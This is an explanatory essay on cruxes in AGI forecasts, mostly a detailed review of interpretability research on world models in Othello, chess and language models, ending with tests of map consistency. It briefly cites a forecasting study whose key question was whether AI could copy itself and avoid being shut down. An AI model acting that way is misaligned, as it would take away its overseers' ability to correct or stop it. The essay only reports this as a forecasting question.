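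Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has a deeper version of the objection. Humans developed language, science and technology without examples to copy. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicted that language models would not reach that level and that a different, more brain-like approach would. But he also expected the new approach to need surprisingly little computing power and to progress very quickly once someone found it. So sharing his doubts about language models isn't enough reason for a forecaster to conclude that AGI is far off.

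Thane Ruthenis, in *A Bear Case* (2025), questioned whether learning in one area carries over to others. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and Ruthenis expected the gains to stay mostly in those areas. He thought AGI needed a few more insights and guessed it would take 5 to 15 years.

METR's latest tests give this position some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap in November 2026,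 but not whether it is closing, which Ruthenis's forecast depends on.

Patel had given even odds of AI learning on the job as well as people by 2032. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he has since come to expect superintelligence by 2030, after METR's assessment of Anthropic and a conversation with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Even someone who still considers continual learning an unsolved problem has to estimate how long it will stay unsolved, and Scott Alexander's argument about new paradigms applies here too.

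### Cruxes about the speed of research

How much AI is already helping researchers has become a crux of its own. Cotra works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. In a simple model, that improvement depends equally on researchers' labor L and on computing power for experiments C:

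rate of improvement ∝ √L · √C

With C unchanged, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor, so the range of 2 to 3 becomes a labor uplift of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

The result depends heavily on C. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that compute for experiments, as distinct from training, probably drove some of the acceleration. In Cotra's formula, four times as much experimental compute would double the rate of improvement with no extra labor.

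Tadepalli also objects to the step from SAR to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. Lifland and colleagues gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People with long timelines often think outside factors, such as the need to collect data in other fields, will slow that step. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about other fields.

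Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would delay the automated coder milestone by about 20 months if the coder must handle real work and real-world horizons also double every four months. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

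### What surveys add

In a survey of 475 respondents by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. It is the most direct poll on whether AGI requires something current approaches lack, though it did not specify what counts as a current approach.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, began in 2025 with 339 experts and 60 skilled forecasters. Its median forecast for AGI is 2050, far from the AI Futures Project's dates. Panels like this show how much informed people disagree, but the median alone doesn't show which questions divide them.

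The institute studied that problem in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It asked 11 people who were worried about AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical to search for short-term questions that would bring their forecasts closer. The best was whether evaluators would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The study was small and concerned risk, not arrival dates, but it suggests that one experiment is unlikely to settle a disagreement between forecasters. The best question it found was also about what AI can do.

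### Cruxes about internal representation

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus put missing world models at the center of their doubts about language models. eggsyntax mentions world models only once in their essay, saying in parentheses that language models seem to build them, as a reason to reject the "stochastic parrot" view. The rest of the essay is about whether language models can reason generally. Knowing that a model contains a map doesn't establish whether it can plan a trip, learn from a mistake or help design its successor.

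## Reading the board inside game-playing models

The best-documented internal world models are the representations of the board inside small networks that predict moves in games. Board games suit this research because the true position is always known. A researcher can check a probe's output square by square, and can work out exactly which moves the altered board would allow after editing a network's activations.

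Most of the work uses Othello, a game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps an unbroken line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own color. The trapped discs then change color, and a disc can change many times in a game. A list of the squares played shows which squares are full, but working out the colors requires tracking every color change.

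### Training on move lists alone

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each game written as a list of squares. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four center squares are full from the start). The network received no board and no rules. At the start of training, the tokens for neighboring squares were no more similar than any other pair.

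On new games, the trained network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on sequences it had never seen was still 0.02%.

They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the activations at a single layer. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained network. So the researchers tried slightly more powerful probes, which compute several weighted sums of the activations, set the negative ones to zero, and take weighted sums of what remains. At the seventh layer, these non-linear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares on the trained network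 and 26.2% on an untrained one.

The untrained network is a control for the possibility that the probe computes the board itself. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation of the colors.

### Playing legally on an altered board

To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the researcher wants the activations to represent a black one. She measures the probe's error L against the altered board, calculates how L depends on each activation, and shifts the activations x in the direction that reduces it:

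x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of each step, and she takes several. She doesn't change the list of moves or the network's weights. Editing one layer isn't enough, because later layers bring back information about the original board and partly undo the change. Li and colleagues got the best results by editing five layers in succession.

The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had N legal moves, they took the N most probable predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 positions, errors averaged 2.68 without editing and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so it could not have occurred in training. Average errors still fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which means the network wasn't just reproducing moves from similar games. This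 is strong evidence that its output depends on an internal board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they used the wrong labels. Their failure had suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than as black or white. This is sensible, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

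A little algebra shows why a linear probe can't convert these labels into colors. Let r be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when r and t have the same sign. A linear probe would compute b + w₁r + w₂t and answer "black" if the result is positive. To be right about both kinds of black disc, it needs

b + w₁ + w₂ > 0 and b − w₁ − w₂ > 0

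Adding these shows that b must be positive. But the two kinds of white disc require

b + w₁ − w₂ < 0 and b − w₁ + w₂ < 0

which makes b negative. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

A linear probe can still recognize empty squares, which make up nearly half the board in an average position. A probe that identified all of those and guessed the color of every other square at random would be right about 73% of the time. The linear probes for black and white scored about 75%. With the new labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose to 99.6%.

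Editing also became easier. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own just by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. The edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the original method and 2.72 with no edit.

The two papers appeared less than a year apart. In between, a forecaster could have cited the failed linear probes as evidence that networks like this don't represent their domain in any simple way, but that conclusion would have rested on a poor choice of labels.

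### What the move list already gives away

High probe scores can mislead as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how well one could predict Othello boards without computing any flips. Garg trained predictors on a summary of the game that recorded who had placed the disc on each square and how long ago. They got about 80% of squares right. The useful measure of a probe is then how much of the remaining gap it closes:

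share of gap closed = (probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

| Probe on Othello-GPT | Accuracy | Baseline without flips | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 74% | 80% | None (below baseline) |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 89% | 80% | 45% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 99% | 81% | 92% |

Garg used less training data than the original studies, so the shares are probably too low, but a baseline that approximated the flips would reduce them. The last row is convincing either way, because its 99% accuracy leaves little for a better baseline to explain.

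A model's internal board may be accurate but have no effect on its output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello networks of several sizes. The smallest, with one layer, chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from its activations. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones that represented a different board, the network's predictions didn't change to match, whereas a four-layer network's did. In an eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although the probes were close to their most accurate there.

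### A bag of local rules

A person following an Othello game can update the board with one short procedure that works anywhere on it. They start from each new disc, look in all eight directions, pass over the opponent's discs until they reach one of the mover's own, and flip everything in between. Othello-GPT appears to do something messier. Researchers who analyzed its computations in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board.

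Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, extended that work. They cite the example of a neuron, a single unit within a layer, that follows this rule:

*If A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".*

The four squares lie in a line, and D4 is always full because it is one of the center squares. A player who moves at A4 often flips the discs next to it, so those discs then belong to the opponent of whoever moves next. This makes the rule a good guess, but it doesn't depend on who owned the discs before the move. If B4 already belonged to the player who moved at A4, nothing in that line flips, and C4 may still be "mine". Other neurons then have to outweigh the error in later layers. The rule also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

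Othello-GPT seems to pick out legal moves in a similar way, with neurons that respond when a particular line of discs makes a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron with a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that responded to a chosen pattern. For squares away from the center, when that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. These neurons therefore help the network identify legal moves, but in most cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without them, so other mechanisms must contribute.

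Nanda and colleagues had already noticed signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. This became more common toward the end, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the network's internal board worked in the second half of the game too, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both shortcuts and the board.

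Othello-GPT also makes the most mistakes at the end of the game. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, not just how often its top choice is illegal, and found that this total rises to about 7% by the 58th move. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also tell whether an illegal move was onto an occupied square, trapped nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information.

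None of this is evidence against the internal board. The local rules describe how the network computes the board, and the editing experiments show that the board affects the network's predictions. A network of this kind may not be able to use a much tidier method. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would require one layer per move, and a game can have 60 moves, while Othello-GPT has eight layers. It has to work out the whole position in a few parallel steps, and many local checks may well be a good way to do that.

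The bag of heuristics matters more for how well the network could use its board outside the game it was trained on. A general procedure for flipping pieces would still work on a larger board or after a small change to the rules, while a collection of heuristics about particular squares might have to be relearned.

### The 2025 replication

Othello-GPT is one small network, so its internal board could be peculiar to it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3–6%.

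Yuan and Søgaard consider their results much stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier studies, mainly because different models end up with similar activations. For pairs of models, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and measured how well the two sets lined up. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

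But the replication didn't use probes to compare the activations with the true board, and it didn't edit the activations. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and with that many random games they still chose illegal moves 27–38% of the time. Their activations were similar even though they played badly, so similar activations can't show that a model has an accurate board. Nor do they count against the bag of heuristics, since different models could learn similar local rules. The replication does establish that learning to play legally from move lists doesn't depend on one network design, but it adds much less to the evidence about how the models do it.

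### Chess models trained on human games

The successful edits to Othello-GPT were all made on the version trained on random games. The same techniques worked poorly on another version, trained on championship games, which chose illegal moves about 5% of the time. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) suspected that the championship version had seen too few games, only about 130,000, and so switched to chess and used 16 million human games.

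The models received each game as a string of characters in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. The larger of the two had 16 layers and 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. In a sample of 100 games it played, every game had diverged from all the training games by the tenth turn, so it wasn't copying whole games.

Linear probes classified each square as empty or holding one of the 12 kinds of chess piece with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this representation of the board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece rose from 41% to 92%. The edits were less precise than those in Othello, and in one example, deleting a pawn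 also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

The model had also learned something about the players' skill. Estimating skill helps with prediction because strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

Karvonen then represented skill as a direction in the model's activations that could be added or subtracted, found, for example, by subtracting the average activations in games between weak players from the average in games between strong ones. Against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, adding this direction raised the model's win rate from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it reduced the win rate to 11.9%. The gain was much larger when games began with 20 random moves, with the win rate rising from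 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that after such an opening the model predicts the moves of weak players. If so, its ordinary play understated its ability, and forecasters should consider that when a language model fails at a task, it may be predicting how a less capable person would perform.

### Looking ahead in a chess engine

The best-known evidence that a network can also work out what will happen next comes from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Such engines usually combine a neural network with a separate program that searches through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program.

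The chess network Jenner's team used has the same basic design as a language model, with each of the 64 squares treated as a token, but it isn't a language model. Its input is a chess position rather than a list of moves, and it assigns probabilities to moves without continuing a text. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the original network also receives earlier positions, so the team used a version fine-tuned to rely only on the current one.

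The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles that each had a single winning move. They kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. A player has to foresee this third move to know that the first is good.

Jenner and colleagues looked for the third move inside the network by making a small change to each position that altered the best move. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect among the ordinary squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower it to 37%.

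One component of the network passes information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting just one of its roughly 1.5 million similar numbers to zero cut a 50% chance of the right move to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy when the network had found a single best line.

These results show that a network can learn to look ahead within one pass through its layers. They don't show that it does so in most positions, because the researchers chose puzzles where looking ahead was likely to matter. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), reports that a chess network's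 learned preferences among moves (its priors) override its look-ahead.

### From game boards to AGI forecasts

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess model both represent the board internally in a form that can be decoded, and both use it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went further, writing that the Othello work supports the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", which he connected to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that edits to the models' activations establish that a learned board plays a part in predicting moves, and that calling this board a world model doesn't justify any wider claim.

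One of those wider claims is consistency, which Cao and colleagues note the championship version of Othello-GPT lacks. The probing and editing experiments also don't show whether the knowledge carries over to other games, because they test the network on the game it was trained to play. *MetaOthello* (2026) varies the rules so that the same moves produce different boards, but it trains its models on those different rules.

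The results are even weaker evidence about models trained on ordinary text. Game transcripts contain almost nothing except the consequences of the rules, and Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games. Most text describes the world incompletely and mixes fact with opinion, fiction and mistakes. Yuan and Søgaard found that earlier training on language often made Othello harder to learn. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 chose illegal moves 49% of the time when it started from scratch and 74% when it had first been trained on language.

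In 2022, Othello-GPT was a good reason to abandon the view that next-token prediction can produce only surface statistics. But the hypothesis that AGI needs a new idea is a weaker claim, and someone who holds it can readily accept that a network will learn an eight-by-eight board from millions of games. Another successful probe of such a network is therefore likely whether or not AGI needs a new idea, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should hardly change a forecast.

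## Maps and dates inside language models

Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves. Chatbots learn mostly from ordinary text, so their nearest equivalent to the Othello board is the world the text describes. The easiest parts of that world to check are where places are and when things happened. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of both in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

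They compiled six lists of roughly 20,000 to 40,000 names each. Three contained places, with their coordinates, in the world, the United States and New York City. The others contained historical figures with their years of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to predict the coordinates or date. They scored the probe on names that played no part in the fitting, using

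R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| Llama-2 size | World | United States | New York City | Historical figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
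| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher on every list. The New York list was the hardest, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because few people write about most of the city's schools, bridges and housing projects. A more flexible, non-linear probe did hardly any better, reaching 0.926 on the world list with the largest model. Asking the model for a place's location before giving the name made little difference.

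### Countries or coordinates?

A high score on the world list doesn't prove that Llama-2 represents coordinates, because the model might represent only which country each place is in. A probe could then give each place the latitude and longitude of its country's center, and every French town would land in the middle of France. The map would be in the probe, which would have learned it from the researchers' labels.

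To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to locate places in that country. They measured the *proximity error*, which for Lima is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lima than Lima's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the probe was fitted on other places in the same country and 0.164 when it wasn't. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the middle of the map, but not in the right spot.

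Gurnee and Tegmark considered this only weak evidence that the model represents coordinates, since it might instead represent larger regions that cross borders. The results for dates were much stronger, as leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how accurately a location's coordinates can be predicted from its country alone. Placing every location at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model's score on the world list. Within countries, the correlation between true latitudes and those predicted from the smallest Llama-2 model was only 0.35.

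Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the probe's training data, and the probe then did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. The probe has far fewer clues to a missing continent than to a missing country, which usually has neighbors in the data that share its climate, language or history. The model might still have a sound internal map, and the probe might need examples from every continent to convert the map's coordinates to latitude and longitude.

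### Space and time neurons

A few individual neurons in Llama-2 respond strongly to where a place is or when something happened, although nobody trained them on coordinates or dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found them by looking for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They then set one time neuron in the smallest model to a range of values while the model predicted the decade of a famous song, film or book. Changing this value could change the predicted decade for all three.

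The researchers also switched neurons off. Without one space neuron, the model's loss on the word "Europe" rose by 1.97 at the end of a phrase calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, meaning the word's probability fell to about a seventh of its original value. But this was the largest increase in a collection of Wikipedia text, so it doesn't show how much the neuron usually matters.

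Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited whole patterns of activations in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When they changed a city's activations so that a probe located it more accurately, the models' last-layer activations also predicted its country better, and next-word predictions about location improved. Edits that made the probe less accurate had the opposite effect. So the models use this information, although an edit that moves a city toward France may also strengthen a simple signal that the city is in France.

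### Maps from word counts

The most serious alternative explanation is that maps and timelines come from simple statistics about which words appear together. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from such statistics. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. Gurnee and Tegmark cited both studies but noted that earlier work of this kind covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

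Barenholtz repeated their test with static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers, one per word, computed from the words that tend to appear nearby. The vector for a name was the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name. These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for the smallest Llama-2 model.

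Part of the gap comes from ambiguous names. When Barenholtz used vectors for particular Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places and people that share a name, the scores rose to 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. Llama-2 scored about 0.90 and 0.82 on the same items. Its median error was 758 kilometers, compared with 2,448 for the article vectors.

Some of the clues have little to do with geography. The vectors for names of places farther east are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the vectors for names of places farther west are closer to those for the names of American universities.

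### Why the months form a circle

In Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, the mathematics explains why word counts produce such tidy shapes. Let P_ij be how often words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j how often each appears at all. Programs such as word2vec, released in 2013, give each word a vector so that the product of two words' vectors (multiply them number by number and add up the results) approximates

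M_ij ≈ ln( P_ij / (P_i·P_j) )

M_ij is positive when words i and j appear together more often than chance would predict. The key assumption is that, for words such as months, M_ij depends only on how far apart they are in time. It would then be the same for January and March as for June and August.

To see what follows, take an invented scale on which M is 6 for a month with itself, 5 for neighboring months, 4 for months two apart, and so on down to 0 for months six apart. Writing these values in a 12-by-12 table makes each row the same as the one above, shifted by one place. Now give each month a value from a wave that completes one cycle a year: 1 for January, 0.866 for February, 0.5 for March, 0 for April, and so on down to −1 for July and back up. Multiplying January's row by these values and adding up gives

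6(1) + 10(0.866) + 8(0.5) + 6(0) + 4(−0.5) + 2(−0.866) + 0(−1) = 14.9

Each of the multipliers 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 combines the two months that are equally far from January. April's row gives 0 and July's gives −14.9. Every row gives 14.9 times that month's own value, so the table scales the wave without changing its shape. The same is true of a second wave that peaks in April.

Patterns with this property are the *principal components* of the month vectors, the independent directions in which they vary. The larger a pattern's multiplier, the more the vectors vary in that direction. Waves with three cycles a year have a multiplier of only 2, and the other waves have smaller ones. The two yearly waves therefore account for 83% of the variation among the months. Plotting each month's value on one yearly wave against its value on the other puts January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1,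 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months evenly spaced around the same circle.

In real text, Karkada and colleagues found that M falls off roughly exponentially with time. That changes the multipliers but not the waves.

Historical years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. The longest wave rises over most of the timeline, and a linear probe can estimate the year by adding shorter waves in the right proportions to approximate a straight line. Places work similarly, with waves running across a map in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, the probe's squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of components. Halving this upper bound on the error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

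The predicted shapes appeared both in word vectors computed from Wikipedia and inside large language models. The months still formed a circle in the right order even after the researchers removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics (the analysis left out "May", which has other meanings). This can happen because many other words are seasonal. "Ski", for example, appears more often near "December" than near "August", and enough of these associations can put the months in order.

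### What models do with the circle

Language models can use a shape that came from word counts. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent days and months in circles. They gave the models problems such as "Two days from Monday is", then moved the day to another day's position on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing all of the layer's activations.

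Representing days and months in a circle isn't enough to solve the problems, however. GPT-2 did this but got only 8 of 49 day problems and 10 of 144 month problems right, about as many as guessing would. Llama 3 8B got 143 of the month problems right.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by ordinary addition, rather than by rotating halfway around a circle of months. It treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer 14, or sometimes 114.

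The same 28 neurons in one layer help with ordinary addition, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons also use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The model seems to use the circle of months to read the question and express the answer, and a general adding mechanism to do the sum.

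Researchers also disagree about whether the space between two days on the circle means anything. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved a model's activations along the curve from one day to another, and its answers went through the days in between in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, the answers jumped. They made these edits close to the model's output, but when Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made similar edits in an early layer, the output changed in seven steps.

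They also tested whether points between two days represent times of day. Moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large edit in another direction changed it by one to two hours. The days lie in a circle, but the model apparently treats them as seven separate values.

### Other uses of space and time

The clearest example from a commercial model involves a much smaller space, a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve. Later components twist the curve to estimate how much room remains, and the model uses that estimate to decide whether to start a new line. Interventions confirmed this account, showing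 that the model's line breaks depend on the geometry.

Evidence about dates and places is more mixed. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) identifies a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that affects whether it uses the past or future tense for a given year. However, transplanting the component along that direction from four-digit numbers that weren't dates worked more than 90% of the time in early layers, so the direction may partly represent whether a number looks like a year. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with more linear representations of dates reason better about time in widely used languages, but better models may simply have both. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that probes could recover some of the information relevant to spatial reasoning, but that this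 information only weakly influenced the models' decisions.

A model that knows roughly where a city is may also not know its neighborhoods. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and compared the answers with Airbnb listings. Before extra training, two of the models scored below a baseline that picked listings at random. The scoring rewarded similar wording, so style may explain some of the shortfall. After training, models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen, but models that received a continuous encoding of the location did better in parts of the city left out of training.

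New places can also be hard to add. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on geometric problems about 5,075 cities. Models trained on different sets of problems developed similar maps, but further training on some kinds of problem prevented new cities from fitting into those maps properly. Some models don't form a map at all, such as one trained on planetary orbits.

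### What a map is worth to a forecaster

These maps come from word statistics, but that is not a reason to dismiss them. Othello-GPT also learned its board from statistics about moves, and both the board and the circle of days affect what the models do.

But a feature that word2vec also has is weak evidence about whether AGI needs a new idea. Someone who thinks present methods will fail should still expect a large language model to learn at least as much geography as word2vec, a word-counting program from 2013. If a successful probe is 99% likely under the current-approach hypothesis and 97% likely under the new-idea hypothesis, its likelihood ratio is 1.02. That would raise the probability of the current-approach hypothesis from 70% to 70.4%. The 65% forecast used earlier would move by half as much, or 0.2 percentage points.

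Structure that language models have and word vectors lack is potentially more informative. The shared adding mechanism, for example, shows that ordinary training can produce a procedure that works across several subjects. But a forecaster who already knew that Llama could add numbers and months would learn more about how it adds than about what it can do. The failure on missing continents also calls for caution, because the largest model Barenholtz tested had 7 billion weights and dates from 2023.

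Barenholtz suggests a better test, which uses places whose locations differ from what their names and associations imply. Word vectors should misplace them, so a frontier model that located them correctly would have to be using more than the information in those vectors.

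## Testing whether a model's picture of the world is consistent and carries over

Probes and interventions don't show whether a model's map is consistent or whether its knowledge carries over to new tasks. Keyon Vafa of Harvard and several coauthors designed a test for each, and skeptics about language models often cite the results. Two replies from 2026 explain much of what went wrong in the experiments, but not all of it.

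### Why legal moves prove so little

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues began with domains that have a finite number of states, where each state allows only certain moves and each allowed move leads to one particular next state. Computer scientists call such a system a deterministic finite automaton. Othello is one, and so is a street map if the moves are compass directions.

A model has fully recovered a domain like this if, after every possible sequence of moves, it accepts all the legal continuations and no others. A model that is always right about which next moves are legal meets this standard, but one that is *almost* always right may fall far short of it, as a simplified version of Connect 4 shows.

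In a variant of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full, ignoring any four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened in the game, contains no information about the board. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold from 0 to 1,000 discs, so (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of states have no full column. In all of those states, any move this model picks is legal.

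Longer continuations can expose the problem, but most of them don't. Suppose column 1 holds 990 discs on one board and none on another, and the other columns are empty on both. Any ten moves are legal on either board. Of the nearly two billion possible sequences of eleven moves, only dropping all eleven discs into column 1 distinguishes the boards. A test that tried random continuations would almost never find that sequence.

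### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore based two measures on the continuations that distinguish one state from another. Real models give every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a move as accepted if its probability was above 1%.

To measure *compression*, the researchers pick two sequences of moves that end in the same state. They have the model generate 30 continuations of the first sequence and check whether it would also accept every move in those continuations after the second. A pair fails if the model rejects any move, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass.

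*Distinction* concerns two sequences that end in different states. Let T be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first sequence but not after the second. Let M be the corresponding set according to the model. Then

distinction recall = share of T that the model accepts only after the first sequence

distinction precision = share of M that is truly legal only after the first sequence

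The Connect 4 model that ignores the board treats all states alike, so it would get a perfect score for compression but a recall of 0. A model needs to do well on both measures.

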